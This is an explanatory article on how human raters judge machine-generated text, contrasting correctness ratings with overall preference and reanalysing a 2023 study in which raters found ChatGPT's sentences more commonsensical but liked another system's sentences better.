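# Overall preference and correctness in human evaluation of generated text: how the two judgements are collected and why they can disagree

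## Ratings, comparisons and criteria in judging generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and judge how good it is. The programs include translators, summarisers, chatbots and systems that turn a table of measurements into a weather report. Researchers use the judgements to decide which of two systems, or two versions of the same system, writes better.

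Two judgements are common in human evaluation of generated text. Correctness is whether the text is free of mistakes and makes sense. Overall preference is how much the reader likes the text, or which of two texts the reader likes better, all things considered. The same two systems can rank in one order on correctness and in the opposite order on preference. To explain why, we need to know exactly which question people answered, and in what form.

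### Why people do the judging

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, point out that many different texts can express the same input, each valid in its own context. Automatic scores handle this variation only crudely. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a text shares with one or more reference texts, so a good sentence in different words can score badly. Researchers therefore check automatic scores against human ratings. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, observe that when a score does not track human ratings, researchers doubt the score, regardless of how good the human evaluation was and whether the two were meant to assess the same thing.

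Large language models now do much of the judging too. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Over that period the share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human judgements are now also the standard against which AI judges are checked, as Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, but only 16% of the 2025 papers in the analysis by Yang and colleagues reported such a check. In those that did, the AI judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality and much less well on narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, where the median correlations were around 0.4 or lower.

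### Ratings and comparisons

A rater is a person who judges generated text for a study. Raters may be crowdworkers, students or specialists in the subject of the text. The rater reads a text, sometimes with the input it was generated from, and answers a question about it by choosing from a fixed set of answers. The answers come in two main formats.

An absolute rating is a score for one text on a fixed scale. Suppose a system has to write a sentence using the words *kettle*, *pour* and *cup*, and produces "Maria pours water from the kettle into a cup." The rater sees only that sentence and the question "How much sense does this sentence make, from 1 (none) to 4 (complete sense)?", and answers 4.

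In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two texts for the same input. For example, the rater sees Maria's sentence next to one from another system, "Half asleep, Maria pours the kettle into her grandmother's chipped cup." When asked "Which sentence do you like better, or do you like them the same?", the rater picks the second sentence.

Researchers usually average the ratings for each system, and turn the comparisons into a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a system wins under some stated rule for ties. Ratings have been much the more common format. In their survey of 478 evaluations from 2000 to 2019, Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 in which raters scored texts directly, one at a time, and 72 in which they ranked several against one another. (Most of the rest used other methods, such as timing people at a task or asking whether they agreed with a statement about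 the text.)

### Correctness, goodness and features

The format is how the rater answers, and the criterion is the aspect of quality the rater judges. Belz and colleagues (2020) sort criteria into three classes.

For a *correctness* criterion, one can state when a text is as good as it can be on that criterion. For example, a sentence with no grammatical errors cannot be made more grammatical, and a summary meant to express everything in a table is complete when it does so.

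A *goodness* criterion has no upper limit. Fluency is the standard example. Even a text that reads without difficulty might flow better with a different word or order of clauses. Evaluators can say which of two texts is more fluent, but they generally can't say when a text is as fluent as it could be.

More of a *feature* is not always better. Specificity, meaning how closely a text is tied to its particular context, is a feature because only some texts should be specific. Humour is another, since it suits a story but not a nursing report. Which class a criterion belongs to can also depend on the setting. A reviewer of the 2020 paper noted that less fluency might be better in expressionist poetry, which would make fluency a feature there rather than a kind of goodness.

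Belz and colleagues combine these classes with two further distinctions, both important to what "correct" means. A criterion may concern a text's form, its content, or both. The rater may judge the text on its own, against the input, or against an outside source such as world knowledge. "The cup drinks Maria" is well formed but makes no sense, while a sensible sentence can still misreport the table it was meant to describe. If evaluators ask only whether a text is correct, raters have to guess which of these faults counts.

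The classification has since grown into a catalogue called QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy). *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) derives 114 criteria from surveys covering 933 evaluation experiments. It keeps the three classes but defines correctness more strictly. A correctness criterion now rests on a finite set of countable errors, and a text is perfect when it has none of them. Goodness criteria usually combine several factors without separating them. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), an extended account of the catalogue, places obedience to common sense under correctness of content and specificity under features.

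Overall preference is harder to classify. It resembles a goodness criterion, since a text could always be liked more, and QCET lists win rate among the goodness criteria. But Howcroft and colleagues placed studies that simply asked people which text they preferred under a "maximally underspecified quality criterion", and Yang and colleagues, sorting thousands of criterion names into QCET, needed an extra category outside its classes for overall quality and preference. The difficulty is that each rater decides which qualities matter. One person may care most about mistakes and another about charm, and both are answering the question properly. Correctness may therefore be part of preference rather than its opposite, but its weight is not fixed.

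### Criterion and format are separate choices

Belz and colleagues distinguish the criterion from the format of the judgement, which are easy to confuse because certain pairs occur so often. In their account, a criterion does not specify how it is assessed. A criterion combined with a mode of evaluation, such as whether the rater sees the work of one system or of several side by side, is a measure. A measure combined with the details of the experiment (how many raters, which texts, what scale, what instructions) is a complete method. In principle, any criterion can be combined with any mode. The extended QCET paper gives sample questions in both formats for each criterion. For spelling, a rater can judge to what degree one text is free of spelling errors, or which of several texts has the fewest.

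The same can be done for the two judgements at issue here.

| | Absolute rating of one text | Pairwise comparison of two texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | "How free of mistakes is this sentence, from 1 (many mistakes) to 4 (none)?" | "Which of these two sentences has fewer mistakes, or are they the same?" |
| **Overall preference** | "How much do you like this sentence overall, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much)?" | "Which of these two sentences do you like better overall, or do you like them the same?" |

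All four questions are reasonable, but discussions of the subject usually contrast "correctness ratings" (the top left cell) with "pairwise preference" (the bottom right cell). A scale suits correctness because the top of the scale has a fixed meaning, which is that the text has no errors. A comparison suits liking because people could always like a text more. But this contrast changes both the format and the criterion. If system A wins on correctness ratings and system B wins on pairwise preference, the reason may be that people like something other than correctness, or that they judge differently when they see two texts together. In the second case, B might also have won a pairwise comparison on correctness. A researcher cannot separate these explanations with the two cells alone, but can do so by also collecting pairwise judgements of correctness (the top right cell). Moving along the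 top row changes only the format, and moving down the right-hand column changes only the criterion.

In the extended QCET paper, Belz and colleagues write that two good evaluations of the same criterion should mostly agree about which of two systems is better, whether raters see one system at a time or two. If so, the missing cells are a minor omission, but this expectation still has to be checked against the evidence on formats. Some researchers already record criterion and format separately. The evaluation datasheet in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of paired sentences in Quebec French, has an entry for absolute or relative assessment, with a note that any criterion can go with either.

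### How published studies name their criteria

To place a study in the grid, a reader needs to know what its raters were judging, and published reports often don't make this clear. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from the specialist conferences on text generation and found 204 different names for criteria, which they reduced to 71 criteria they considered distinct. Some names were duplicates, while others had several meanings. "Fluency" had 15, counting combinations. Belz and colleagues cite one paper that defines a fluent text as grammatical and well formed, and another that defines it as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". Under the second definition, a rater would have to mark down a smooth sentence that made no sense. Two studies could therefore both report which system was most fluent but have measured different things.

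The best evidence of what a study measured is the question its raters saw. Belz and colleagues make this a rule in the QCET paper, going by the question when it disagrees with the criterion's name or definition. One such case is a 2018 study of "naturalness" whose raters judged whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, though native speakers can say things that are unnatural in the circumstances. The question is also what papers most often leave out. It was missing from 311 of the 478 evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues examined, while the definition was missing from 279 and the name from 98. In fifty cases the prompt mixed two or more criteria, so raters may have weighed them differently.

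The figure of 71 is uncertain because it depends on how the surveyors interpreted incomplete reports. In trials before the final version of their guidelines, they agreed only weakly about which criterion a paper had assessed (an alpha of 0.25 at best, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might well arrive at 60 or 90. The weak agreement also suggests that the papers were unclear about what they had measured, since other readers are unlikely to do better than specialists with the text in front of them.

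Reporting has since improved gradually, but large gaps remain. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion after using a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. Authors often omit how they trained their raters, how they settled disagreements and how far the raters agreed, especially in studies that evaluate models. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers by hand and found that only around half included the guidelines for raters or justified the choice of criteria, even when any information at all counted. The names of criteria also still vary widely. Yang and colleagues collected 7,418 distinct wordings from human and AI evaluations together. After they grouped these, fluency was the most common criterion in human evaluation, and overall quality or preference was the sixth. But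 they grouped the wordings by name alone, and a name like "fluency" is poor evidence of what raters judged.

Raters may not judge two criteria separately even when the criteria have different names. Belz and colleagues note correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between criteria as different as readability and similarity of meaning, and some of these come from studies that deliberately collected the two ratings separately to keep raters from conflating them. The better systems may have been better on every criterion, or the raters may have given much the same verdict whatever they were asked.

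### What counts as divergence

From here on, *divergence* means that the same texts or systems rank differently on correctness than on overall preference. The clearest case is a reversal, in which A beats B on one judgement and loses to B on the other. A milder case is a tie on one judgement and a clear winner on the other. Divergence is different from disagreement between raters, in which two people answer the same question differently. A single rater can, without contradiction, find A's sentence more correct and like B's better.

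Whether the two judgements disagree can also depend on whether one is ranking texts or systems. Suppose systems A and B each write one sentence for each of ten inputs. On three inputs, A's sentence has fewer mistakes and raters like the two equally. On five others, neither sentence has any mistakes and raters prefer B's. The last two inputs are ties on both correctness and preference. A then wins on correctness by three to zero and B wins on preference by five to zero, so the two judgements rank the systems in opposite orders, even though raters never preferred the less correct sentence.

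## A 2023 experiment in which the two judgements named different winners

In *BOOST*, Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023) compared several systems that write short sentences, including ChatGPT and their own system, also called BOOST. Raters judged ChatGPT's sentences to have better commonsense but preferred BOOST's overall. The paper is mainly about building a sentence generator, but its measurements are unusually useful because raters judged both commonsense and overall preference, and made each judgement both by rating sentences and by choosing between pairs. Most studies leave out at least one of these four combinations.

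### The task and the test sets

The task is to write a simple, grammatical sentence that contains a few given words and describes a common scene in daily life. Given *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, a good system has a man throw the frisbee and his dog catch it, while a bad one has the dog throw it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues devised the task in *CommonGen* (2019) as a test of everyday reasoning, using sets of three to five words that occur together in captions of photographs and videos.

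Lin and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write sentences for the word sets reserved for evaluation, and these sentences serve as the human references. The workers also had to explain which everyday facts they had relied on, so that the scenes would be common ones. Lin's team tried to find careless workers partly by looking for sentences to which the language model GPT-2 gave an especially low probability. These steps favour predictable sentences, so the references are a poor sample of how people write when they want to please a reader. Tian and colleagues used the 993 word sets in CommonGen's development portion, which have about four human sentences each, averaging under twelve words.

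Their second test set came from CSK-PN, a collection introduced in *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023). It contains 4,000 statements from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Half are false, for example that lions live in the ocean. In the original task, a system receives a statement's key terms and has to write a true sentence, so the right answer for a false statement is a denial ("lions don't live in the ocean"). Chen and colleagues scored the answers by checking for a negation such as "not".

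Tian and colleagues drew 993 of the false statements and changed the task so that systems only had to write a plausible sentence from the words. A system could still deny the false statement, but it could also invent circumstances in which the odd combination makes sense. From *ant*, *eat* and *telephone*, one version of BOOST produced "An ant eating a dead fly on the telephone." That sentence is sensible, but it would fail under Chen and colleagues' scoring because it denies nothing. Since a system can answer CSK-PN safely or inventively, judgements of commonsense and liking are likely to disagree there.

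BOOST leaves an existing language model unchanged and adds a much smaller model that adjusts the probabilities of the next word. The smaller model learns from an automatic commonsense scorer, which breaks a sentence into claims (such as "a horse can ride a bicycle") and compares them with a model of everyday knowledge.

BOOST's training did not reward sentences for being likeable. Its best-liked version used Alpaca, an open model with seven billion parameters, and is called "few-shot" because the prompt included a few worked examples. In the study, "ChatGPT" means gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI offered in 2023, so the results don't show how current models would perform.

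### The questionnaire

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned $18 an hour. For each sentence, they answered a question about commonsense and then one about liking. Tian and colleagues defined commonsense knowledge as the basic facts about events and their effects, about what people know, believe and want, and about material objects. They told raters to ignore minor grammatical mistakes. In one worked example, a misspelt, ungrammatical sentence about a dog playing with a frisbee gets full marks.

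The commonsense scale had four points:

- **4:** the rater can find nothing wrong with the sentence's commonsense.
- **3:** the sentence mostly makes sense but is a bit strange or has a minor mistake.
- **2:** the sentence has noticeable mistakes, or is "too general (i.e., would be helpful to add more context)".
- **1:** most of the sentence doesn't make sense.

A rater who chose anything below 4 also had to mark the word or phrase at fault. When Tian and colleagues told workers to pay close attention and point out the faulty part, agreement between raters rose from 0.56 to 0.67 (measured by rank correlation, where 1 means that raters put the sentences in the same order). The paper reports no such figure for liking, so we don't know how far raters agreed on which sentences they liked.

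The second question was "How much do you like this sentence overall?", with the answers *little*, *somewhat*, *good* and *best*. Tian and colleagues told raters that the question had no correct answer. They encouraged raters to consider every aspect of the sentence, including coherence, funniness, creativeness, grammar and the commonsense score they had just given.

The wording and layout have several flaws, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. Point 2 of the commonsense scale mixes two criteria, since a sentence can be too general without containing a mistake. A rater who followed the instructions would mark down a vague but correct sentence, so the commonsense rating partly measures specificity. This probably didn't cause the disagreement, because it should have lowered the score of the system with the more commonplace sentences. According to the paper, that system was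 ChatGPT, which still won on commonsense.

The instructions for the liking question told raters to consider commonsense, which they also scored separately. If raters followed them, a high commonsense score would raise the liking score, making the two judgements less likely to name different winners. But the instructions also mentioned "funniness" and "creativeness", which may have helped BOOST by leading some raters to reward wit they would not otherwise have looked for in a sentence about sunglasses.

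The same person also answered both questions, one straight after the other. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest between text generators whose organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that collecting such ratings in separate tasks makes them less correlated but costs more. Using one rater for both questions should therefore have made the two sets of scores more alike, but they still diverged.

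The effect of the fixed order is harder to determine. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), almost all the annotators filled in the categories in the order shown on screen, and the researchers suspected, but did not test, that the features rated first had shaped the overall rating. In an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. They called 40.0% of the tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but only 33.8% when the order of questions was changed. Tian and colleagues' raters always judged commonsense first. They may have carried that judgement over into their liking scores, or they may have felt that they had already given credit for commonsense and looked for something else. Switching the order for half the raters would have shown which happened.

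### The ratings

Three workers rated each sentence, and Tian and colleagues averaged the scores. The table gives the averages for some of the writers they compared.

| Writer | CommonGen: commonsense | CommonGen: overall | CSK-PN: commonsense | CSK-PN: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference sentences) | 3.49 | 2.99 | none | none |
| ChatGPT | 3.46 | 3.09 | 3.49 | 2.95 |
| BOOST on Alpaca, few-shot | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.38 | 3.18 |
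| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 3.33 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| Alpaca alone, few-shot | 3.32 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| BOOST on GPT-2 | 3.27 | 2.95 | 3.24 | 3.00 |
| A\*esque (an earlier method) | 3.07 | 2.81 | 3.09 | 3.04 |

On CommonGen, the human-written sentences had the highest commonsense rating, but raters liked them less than the sentences from most of the systems. On CSK-PN, ChatGPT had the highest commonsense rating of all the systems but the lowest rating for liking.

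Among the lower-rated writers, however, the two ratings mostly rise together. Tian and colleagues rated ten writers on CommonGen. The correlation between commonsense and liking is 0.70 across all ten, but 0.93 across the eight that remain when ChatGPT and the people are excluded. On CSK-PN, adding ChatGPT to the seven other systems lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.13. Each correlation is based on a handful of averages, so the exact values mean little, but one or two writers clearly account for most of the divergence.

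Other ratings in the paper support this. Tian and colleagues tried BOOST on five base models, and its sentences scored higher than each base model's on commonsense and on liking in both test sets, so raters did care whether sentences made sense. Their liking and commonsense ratings disagreed when they compared writers with different styles, all of whom made fairly few mistakes.

The result for the human references surprised Tian and colleagues, who inspected the references and found them "relatively short and flat", as in "The car drove through the snow." Lin and colleagues had collected the references from crowdworkers, who supplied simple sentences about common scenes, so it is not so surprising that raters with another purpose in mind found them dull.

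The same plainness is an advantage under other rules. In Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite*, a later version of the test, GPT-4 judges under an explicit rule that the simpler and shorter of two sentences is better if both describe the same scene. With that rule, gpt-3.5-turbo beat or tied with the human reference in about half the cases. The quality of CommonGen's references is still a concern. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026) reports near-duplicates and incomplete sentences in the data and introduces a generated training set to replace it.

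The averages are reported without margins of error, so the small gaps are hard to interpret. On CommonGen, the references led few-shot BOOST by 0.05 on commonsense but trailed it by 0.29 on liking. It is safest to read this as a tie on commonsense and a preference for BOOST, which is a milder disagreement than a reversal. The CSK-PN result is closer to a reversal, because ChatGPT led BOOST by 0.11 on commonsense but trailed it by 0.23 on liking.

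### One hundred direct comparisons

Tian and colleagues then ran pairwise comparisons on CSK-PN, which they chose because the gap between BOOST and ChatGPT was larger there. The results may therefore show a bigger divergence than they would with more ordinary words. They picked 100 pairs of sentences at random, with one sentence from each system for the same input, and shuffled the order within each pair. At least two raters judged each pair, and if they disagreed, a third gave the final verdict. Tian and colleagues don't report how often a third rater was needed.

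On commonsense, BOOST won 30 pairs, ChatGPT won 53 and 17 were tied. On overall preference, BOOST won 47, ChatGPT won 28 and 25 were tied.

A sign test gives a rough idea of whether chance could explain these results. It ignores ties and treats every other pair as a fair coin toss, as if the systems were equally good. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 53 to 30 is about 0.015, and for 47 to 28 it is about 0.04. Both leads are therefore probably real, but the lead in liking is less certain, and a few changed verdicts would raise the 0.04 above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

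The comparisons put the two systems in the same order as the ratings did. ChatGPT led on commonsense in both formats, and BOOST led on liking in both. This is good evidence that the criterion caused the reversal and not the format, since BOOST clearly lost the side-by-side comparisons on commonsense. (The paper labels the system in the comparisons only as the version of BOOST trained on the commonsense score alone, without naming its base model. This hardly matters here, because all three BOOST systems in the CSK-PN ratings scored below ChatGPT on commonsense and above it on liking.)

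Despite their names, both formats involved comparison. Workers rated sentences in groups of five on the same topic, and the instructions asked them to compare the sentences. The top answer on the liking scale, *best*, also implies comparison. The study therefore doesn't show how raters would have judged each sentence on its own.

### The sunglasses sentences

Raters could earn a small bonus by explaining their choices. Tian and colleagues concluded from these comments that ChatGPT tended to describe very common situations, which made raters less interested, while BOOST tended to give a more creative context.

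Their example uses the words *wear*, *sunglasses* and *at night*. ChatGPT's sentence began "It is not advisable to wear sunglasses at night" and gave impaired vision and a higher risk of accidents as the reasons. BOOST's sentence was "Someone wears sunglasses at night to avoid the bright lights of the approaching car."

ChatGPT's sentence is the kind of denial that Chen and colleagues built the test set to obtain. It is true and hard to fault on commonsense. BOOST's sentence describes a person doing something slightly unwise for an understandable reason. A strict rater might take a point off because dark glasses are a poor remedy for headlights, but the sentence gives the reader a small scene to imagine. Its appeal can't come from greater length, because it has 14 words, a third fewer than ChatGPT's 21.

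One rater was fed up with sentences of "so-called better commonsense because they are unimpressive". This rater evidently saw that the sentences showed better commonsense but still disliked them. In slides for a talk on the work, Tian, Zhang and Peng (2024) put the point more bluntly, calling ChatGPT "too correct".

This explanation fits the sunglasses pair, but it may not account for the 100 comparisons as a whole. Tian and colleagues don't say how many comments they received, how they analysed them, or how raters voted on the sunglasses pair. Some of the other examples in the paper don't fit. From *ant*, *eat* and *telephone*, ChatGPT wrote "The ant tried to eat the speaker of a miniature telephone", which is neither a common situation nor an obviously sensible one. From *statue*, *liberty* and *alive*, it described the Statue of Liberty looking alive in a glowing sunset, while one version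 of BOOST called the statue a symbol that lives in the hearts of all Americans. Few readers would call BOOST's sentence the more original. The comments are evidence that some raters found ChatGPT's sentences dull, but they don't show that dullness decided most of the pairs.

### What the totals leave open

BOOST led in liking and ChatGPT led in commonsense when the answers were totalled over 100 pairs. As in the earlier example of ten inputs, the two totals can favour different systems even if raters never preferred the less sensible sentence in a pair. Tian and colleagues published only the totals for each question, not how raters answered both questions for each pair.

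Both tables below are invented, but they match the published totals exactly. Rows show the verdict on commonsense, and columns show the verdict on overall preference. In the first table, no pair is reversed.

| No reversals | BOOST liked better | Liked the same | ChatGPT liked better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOOST more commonsensical** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Same commonsense** | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
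| **ChatGPT more commonsensical** | 0 | 25 | 28 | 53 |
| **Total** | 47 | 25 | 28 | 100 |

BOOST wins on overall preference in this experiment because of the 17 pairs in which the two systems tied on commonsense and the 25 in which ChatGPT was judged better on commonsense but was not preferred overall.

The second table has as many reversals as the totals permit.

| Most reversals | BOOST liked better | Liked the same | ChatGPT liked better | Total |
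|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOOST more commonsensical** | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| **Same commonsense** | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| **ChatGPT more commonsensical** | 47 | 6 | 0 | 53 |
| **Total** | 47 | 25 | 28 | 100 |

In this case, raters judge ChatGPT's sentence more sensible but prefer BOOST's in 47 pairs, and do the reverse in 28. Whenever they pick a winner on both questions, they prefer the sentence they judged less sensible. The number of pairs in which ChatGPT won on commonsense and BOOST won on preference could therefore be anything from 0 to 47.

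Neither extreme is likely. The second table would mean that good sense puts people off, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings, where BOOST made every base model both more sensible and better liked. The first table would require a coincidence in which ChatGPT had won on commonsense in all 25 pairs that raters liked equally. It also could not include the rater who was fed up with better commonsense, if that person's verdicts counted. For comparison, if the verdict on liking were unrelated to the verdict on commonsense, we would expect about 25 reversals in BOOST's favour (47% of 53) and about 8 in ChatGPT's.

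ChatGPT won 53 pairs on commonsense but only 28 on liking, so at least 25 of the pairs it won on commonsense were pairs it did not win on liking. By the same reasoning, BOOST won at least 17 pairs on liking that it did not win on commonsense.

The difference between the two questions is also too large to attribute to chance. If each verdict is scored +1 for BOOST, 0 for "same" and −1 for ChatGPT, the average is −0.23 on commonsense and +0.19 on liking, a shift of 0.42. The standard error of that shift depends on the unpublished combinations of verdicts. It is greatest in the second table, at about 0.17, and even then the shift is roughly two and a half standard errors from zero. Changing the question therefore changed the verdicts, at least for these systems and inputs, but we can't tell whether it mainly turned wins into ties or into losses. The nine counts inside the table would settle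 this, but Tian and colleagues published only the six totals around it.

### The authors' caveats

Tian and colleagues add two reasons why the comparison with ChatGPT may not have been fair. ChatGPT's training data ran to 2021 and probably included both test sets. ChatGPT was also much larger than any model they used with BOOST, and it benefited from training on human feedback and from engineering that OpenAI had not made public.

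These are good reasons not to judge BOOST's method by this result, but they do less to weaken the finding that the two judgements diverged. Familiarity with the test data might well have raised ChatGPT's commonsense scores, for instance by making false statements easier to recognise and deny. But raters also judged how much they liked the same system's sentences, and any benefit from model size or memorised data was already in the text they read.

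## What a rating of correctness or commonsense measures

ChatGPT won on commonsense in the BOOST experiment because raters found less wrong with its sentences. What raters count as wrong depends on the standard they apply, and questions such as "Is this correct?" or "Does this make sense?" don't specify one. Two raters can agree on all the facts and still give different scores if one judges whether a sentence is true and the other whether it describes something normal.

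### Five standards

Raters and researchers use at least five standards, often under the same name.

| Standard | Question for the rater | An example that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| True | Is it so? | "Water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest" sounds right but is false. The air is so thin there that water boils at about 70 °C. |
| Plausible | Could it be so, as far as I can tell? | "My neighbour has a brother in Leeds" is plausible even if the neighbour is an only child. |
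| Typical | Is this how things usually go? | "A man bit a dog" is possible, and has no doubt happened, but is not typical. |
| Supported by a source | Does the source I was given back it up? | A listing gives a café's opening time as eight. "The café opens at nine" is unsupported, even if the listing is out of date and the sentence is true. |
| In line with common sense | Does it fit what people take for granted and expect others to know? | "A banana is a berry" is true in botany but goes against common sense. |

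Raters can check whether a source supports a sentence by reading both carefully, but to check whether the sentence is true, they need to know the subject or be allowed to look it up. Raters who know nothing about air pressure might all give the Everest sentence full marks, and their agreement wouldn't show that it was true. If half of them did know, and the scores were split between 4 and 1, the average of 2.5 would suggest a middling sentence, although no rater judged it that way.

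Raters can hardly judge CommonGen sentences for truth, because the scenes are invented, so they have to judge plausibility, typicality or common sense instead. The BOOST scale took a point off for being "a bit strange". A man biting a dog could get a 4 from a rater thinking of what is possible and a 3 from one thinking of what is usual. If many raters judged by what is usual, the commonsense score partly rewarded ordinary scenes, which would have helped ChatGPT.

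### Reasonableness, fluency and informativeness

In *It's Commonsense, isn't it?*, Clinciu, Gkatzia and Mahamood (2021) thought human evaluations of systems with added commonsense knowledge needed "demystifying". Two earlier studies by one research group illustrate the difficulty.

*Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that receives an odd statement, such as "He eats his chips with toothpaste", and has to explain what is wrong with it. Five annotators compared its explanations with those of other systems, 100 pairs at a time, and chose a winner or a tie on three criteria. Fluency covered grammar and readability. "Reasonability" was whether the explanation was reasonable and agreed with common sense. Informativeness was how much new information it gave that helped to explain the problem. This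 last criterion was needed because a system can deny the statement without explaining what is wrong with it. For example, "The school wasn't open for summer" may be a reasonable reply to "The school was open for summer", but it doesn't give a reason.

Raters preferred the new system to a version of GPT-2 trained for the task in 40% of pairs on reasonability, and preferred GPT-2 in 27%. They judged 70% of pairs to be ties on fluency. Agreement between raters, measured by a kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for both reasonability and informativeness but only 0.25 for fluency. Ji and colleagues attribute the low figure to GPT-2 being fluent too, which left little difference between the two texts.

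In the group's second study, *Language Generation with Multi-Hop Reasoning on Commonsense Knowledge Graph* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020), which included the same explanation task, people agreed less readily about sense than about style. The first study found the opposite, so the two together don't show that either is generally easier to agree on.

| Task | Kappa for fluency | Kappa for reasonability |
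|---|---|---|
| Explaining an odd statement (first study) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Explaining an odd statement (second study) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Suggesting what links two events (second study) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Ending a story (second study) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The second study used three annotators instead of five, compared different systems, and told annotators to ignore the input when they judged fluency. Any of these changes might have raised the kappa for fluency. A kappa from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how subjective a criterion is in general.

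The meaning of "reasonability" also changed with the task. For the two story tasks, annotators considered whether the causes and timing of events were consistent. For the explanation task, they mainly checked whether the text properly explained the problem, which is close to what the first study called informativeness.

### Whether common sense has an answer key

A blanket can be cut up with scissors, but the task in the second study treats the statement "She cut up a blanket" as contrary to common sense. Ji and colleagues present their system's explanation, "Blankets are too soft to be cut", as a good one.

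Tests of common sense usually have one right answer for each item, which assumes that people share the same common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, set out to measure how far they do. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, 2,046 people each received 50 claims at random from a set of 4,407. For each claim, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The study asked the second question because common sense includes expecting others to know the same thing.

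*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), which applied the method to AI, gives the example "Experience is imperative to run a country." Of the 22 people who rated this claim, 19 agreed with it and 21 thought that most others would. *Consensus* runs from 0 when people split evenly to 100% when they are unanimous, and is 73% here. *Awareness*, the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view, is 95%. The claim's score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.73 × 0.95), or about 83%. By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", a consensus of about 14%.

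Plainly worded, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. On average, facts scored about nine points higher than opinions. Race and political leaning made little difference. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on a whole set of claims, but most of the groups they found were small or agreed on only a few claims. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Whiting concluded that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

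That conclusion is too strong for sentences about dogs and frisbees. Nearly two thirds of the claims were opinions, and many were proverbs or aphorisms. Each person had rated only about 1% of the claims, so the search for groups used a model's predictions for most of the answers. An answer key is a fair approximation for everyday physical scenes, but a worse one for advice, such as ChatGPT's sentence about sunglasses ("It is not advisable...").

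Nguyen and colleagues also split the raters into two random halves and scored every claim separately in each. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, partly because people disagree and partly because the samples were small. About 23 people rated each claim, so each half had 11 or 12. Three raters per sentence, as in BOOST, would give an even less stable score for any one sentence, although an average over many sentences is much steadier.

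When 35 language models, many of them now old, answered the same two questions, 25 did worse than the median person. For 24 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues compared the commonsense score with the model's rating on LMArena, a site where users choose between the answers of two models. The correlation was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to fairly strong. Users preferred one version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 about 63% of the time, although the two models' commonsense scores were almost the same (78.4% and 76.8%).

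### Crowdworkers and teachers

If common sense is what a community shares, ordinary members are the right people to ask, since a panel of physicists would not represent the community. But finding mistakes in a text takes care and sometimes training.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowdworkers' ratings with those of three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 story fragments written by people and 200 by GPT-2, none longer than 150 words, on scales from 1 to 5. Different crowdworkers rated the human stories on each of three days, so the table gives a range for those ratings.

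| Raters and stories | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, human stories | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowdworkers, GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The crowdworkers barely distinguished the two kinds of story, while the teachers clearly did. The groups differed most in how they rated the relevance of GPT-2's stories, which often strayed from the prompt. A reader has to follow the story to notice this, and many workers evidently didn't follow it. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker's median time per story was 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's.

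Expertise may not explain the whole difference between teachers and crowdworkers. New crowdworkers rated each set of stories, whereas the same teachers rated both sets, a week apart, and so had already read human stories when they rated GPT-2's. Crowdworkers who saw both kinds together also rated GPT-2's stories lower. A second group of teachers, hired online, gave similar results to the first, but they too rated both sets.

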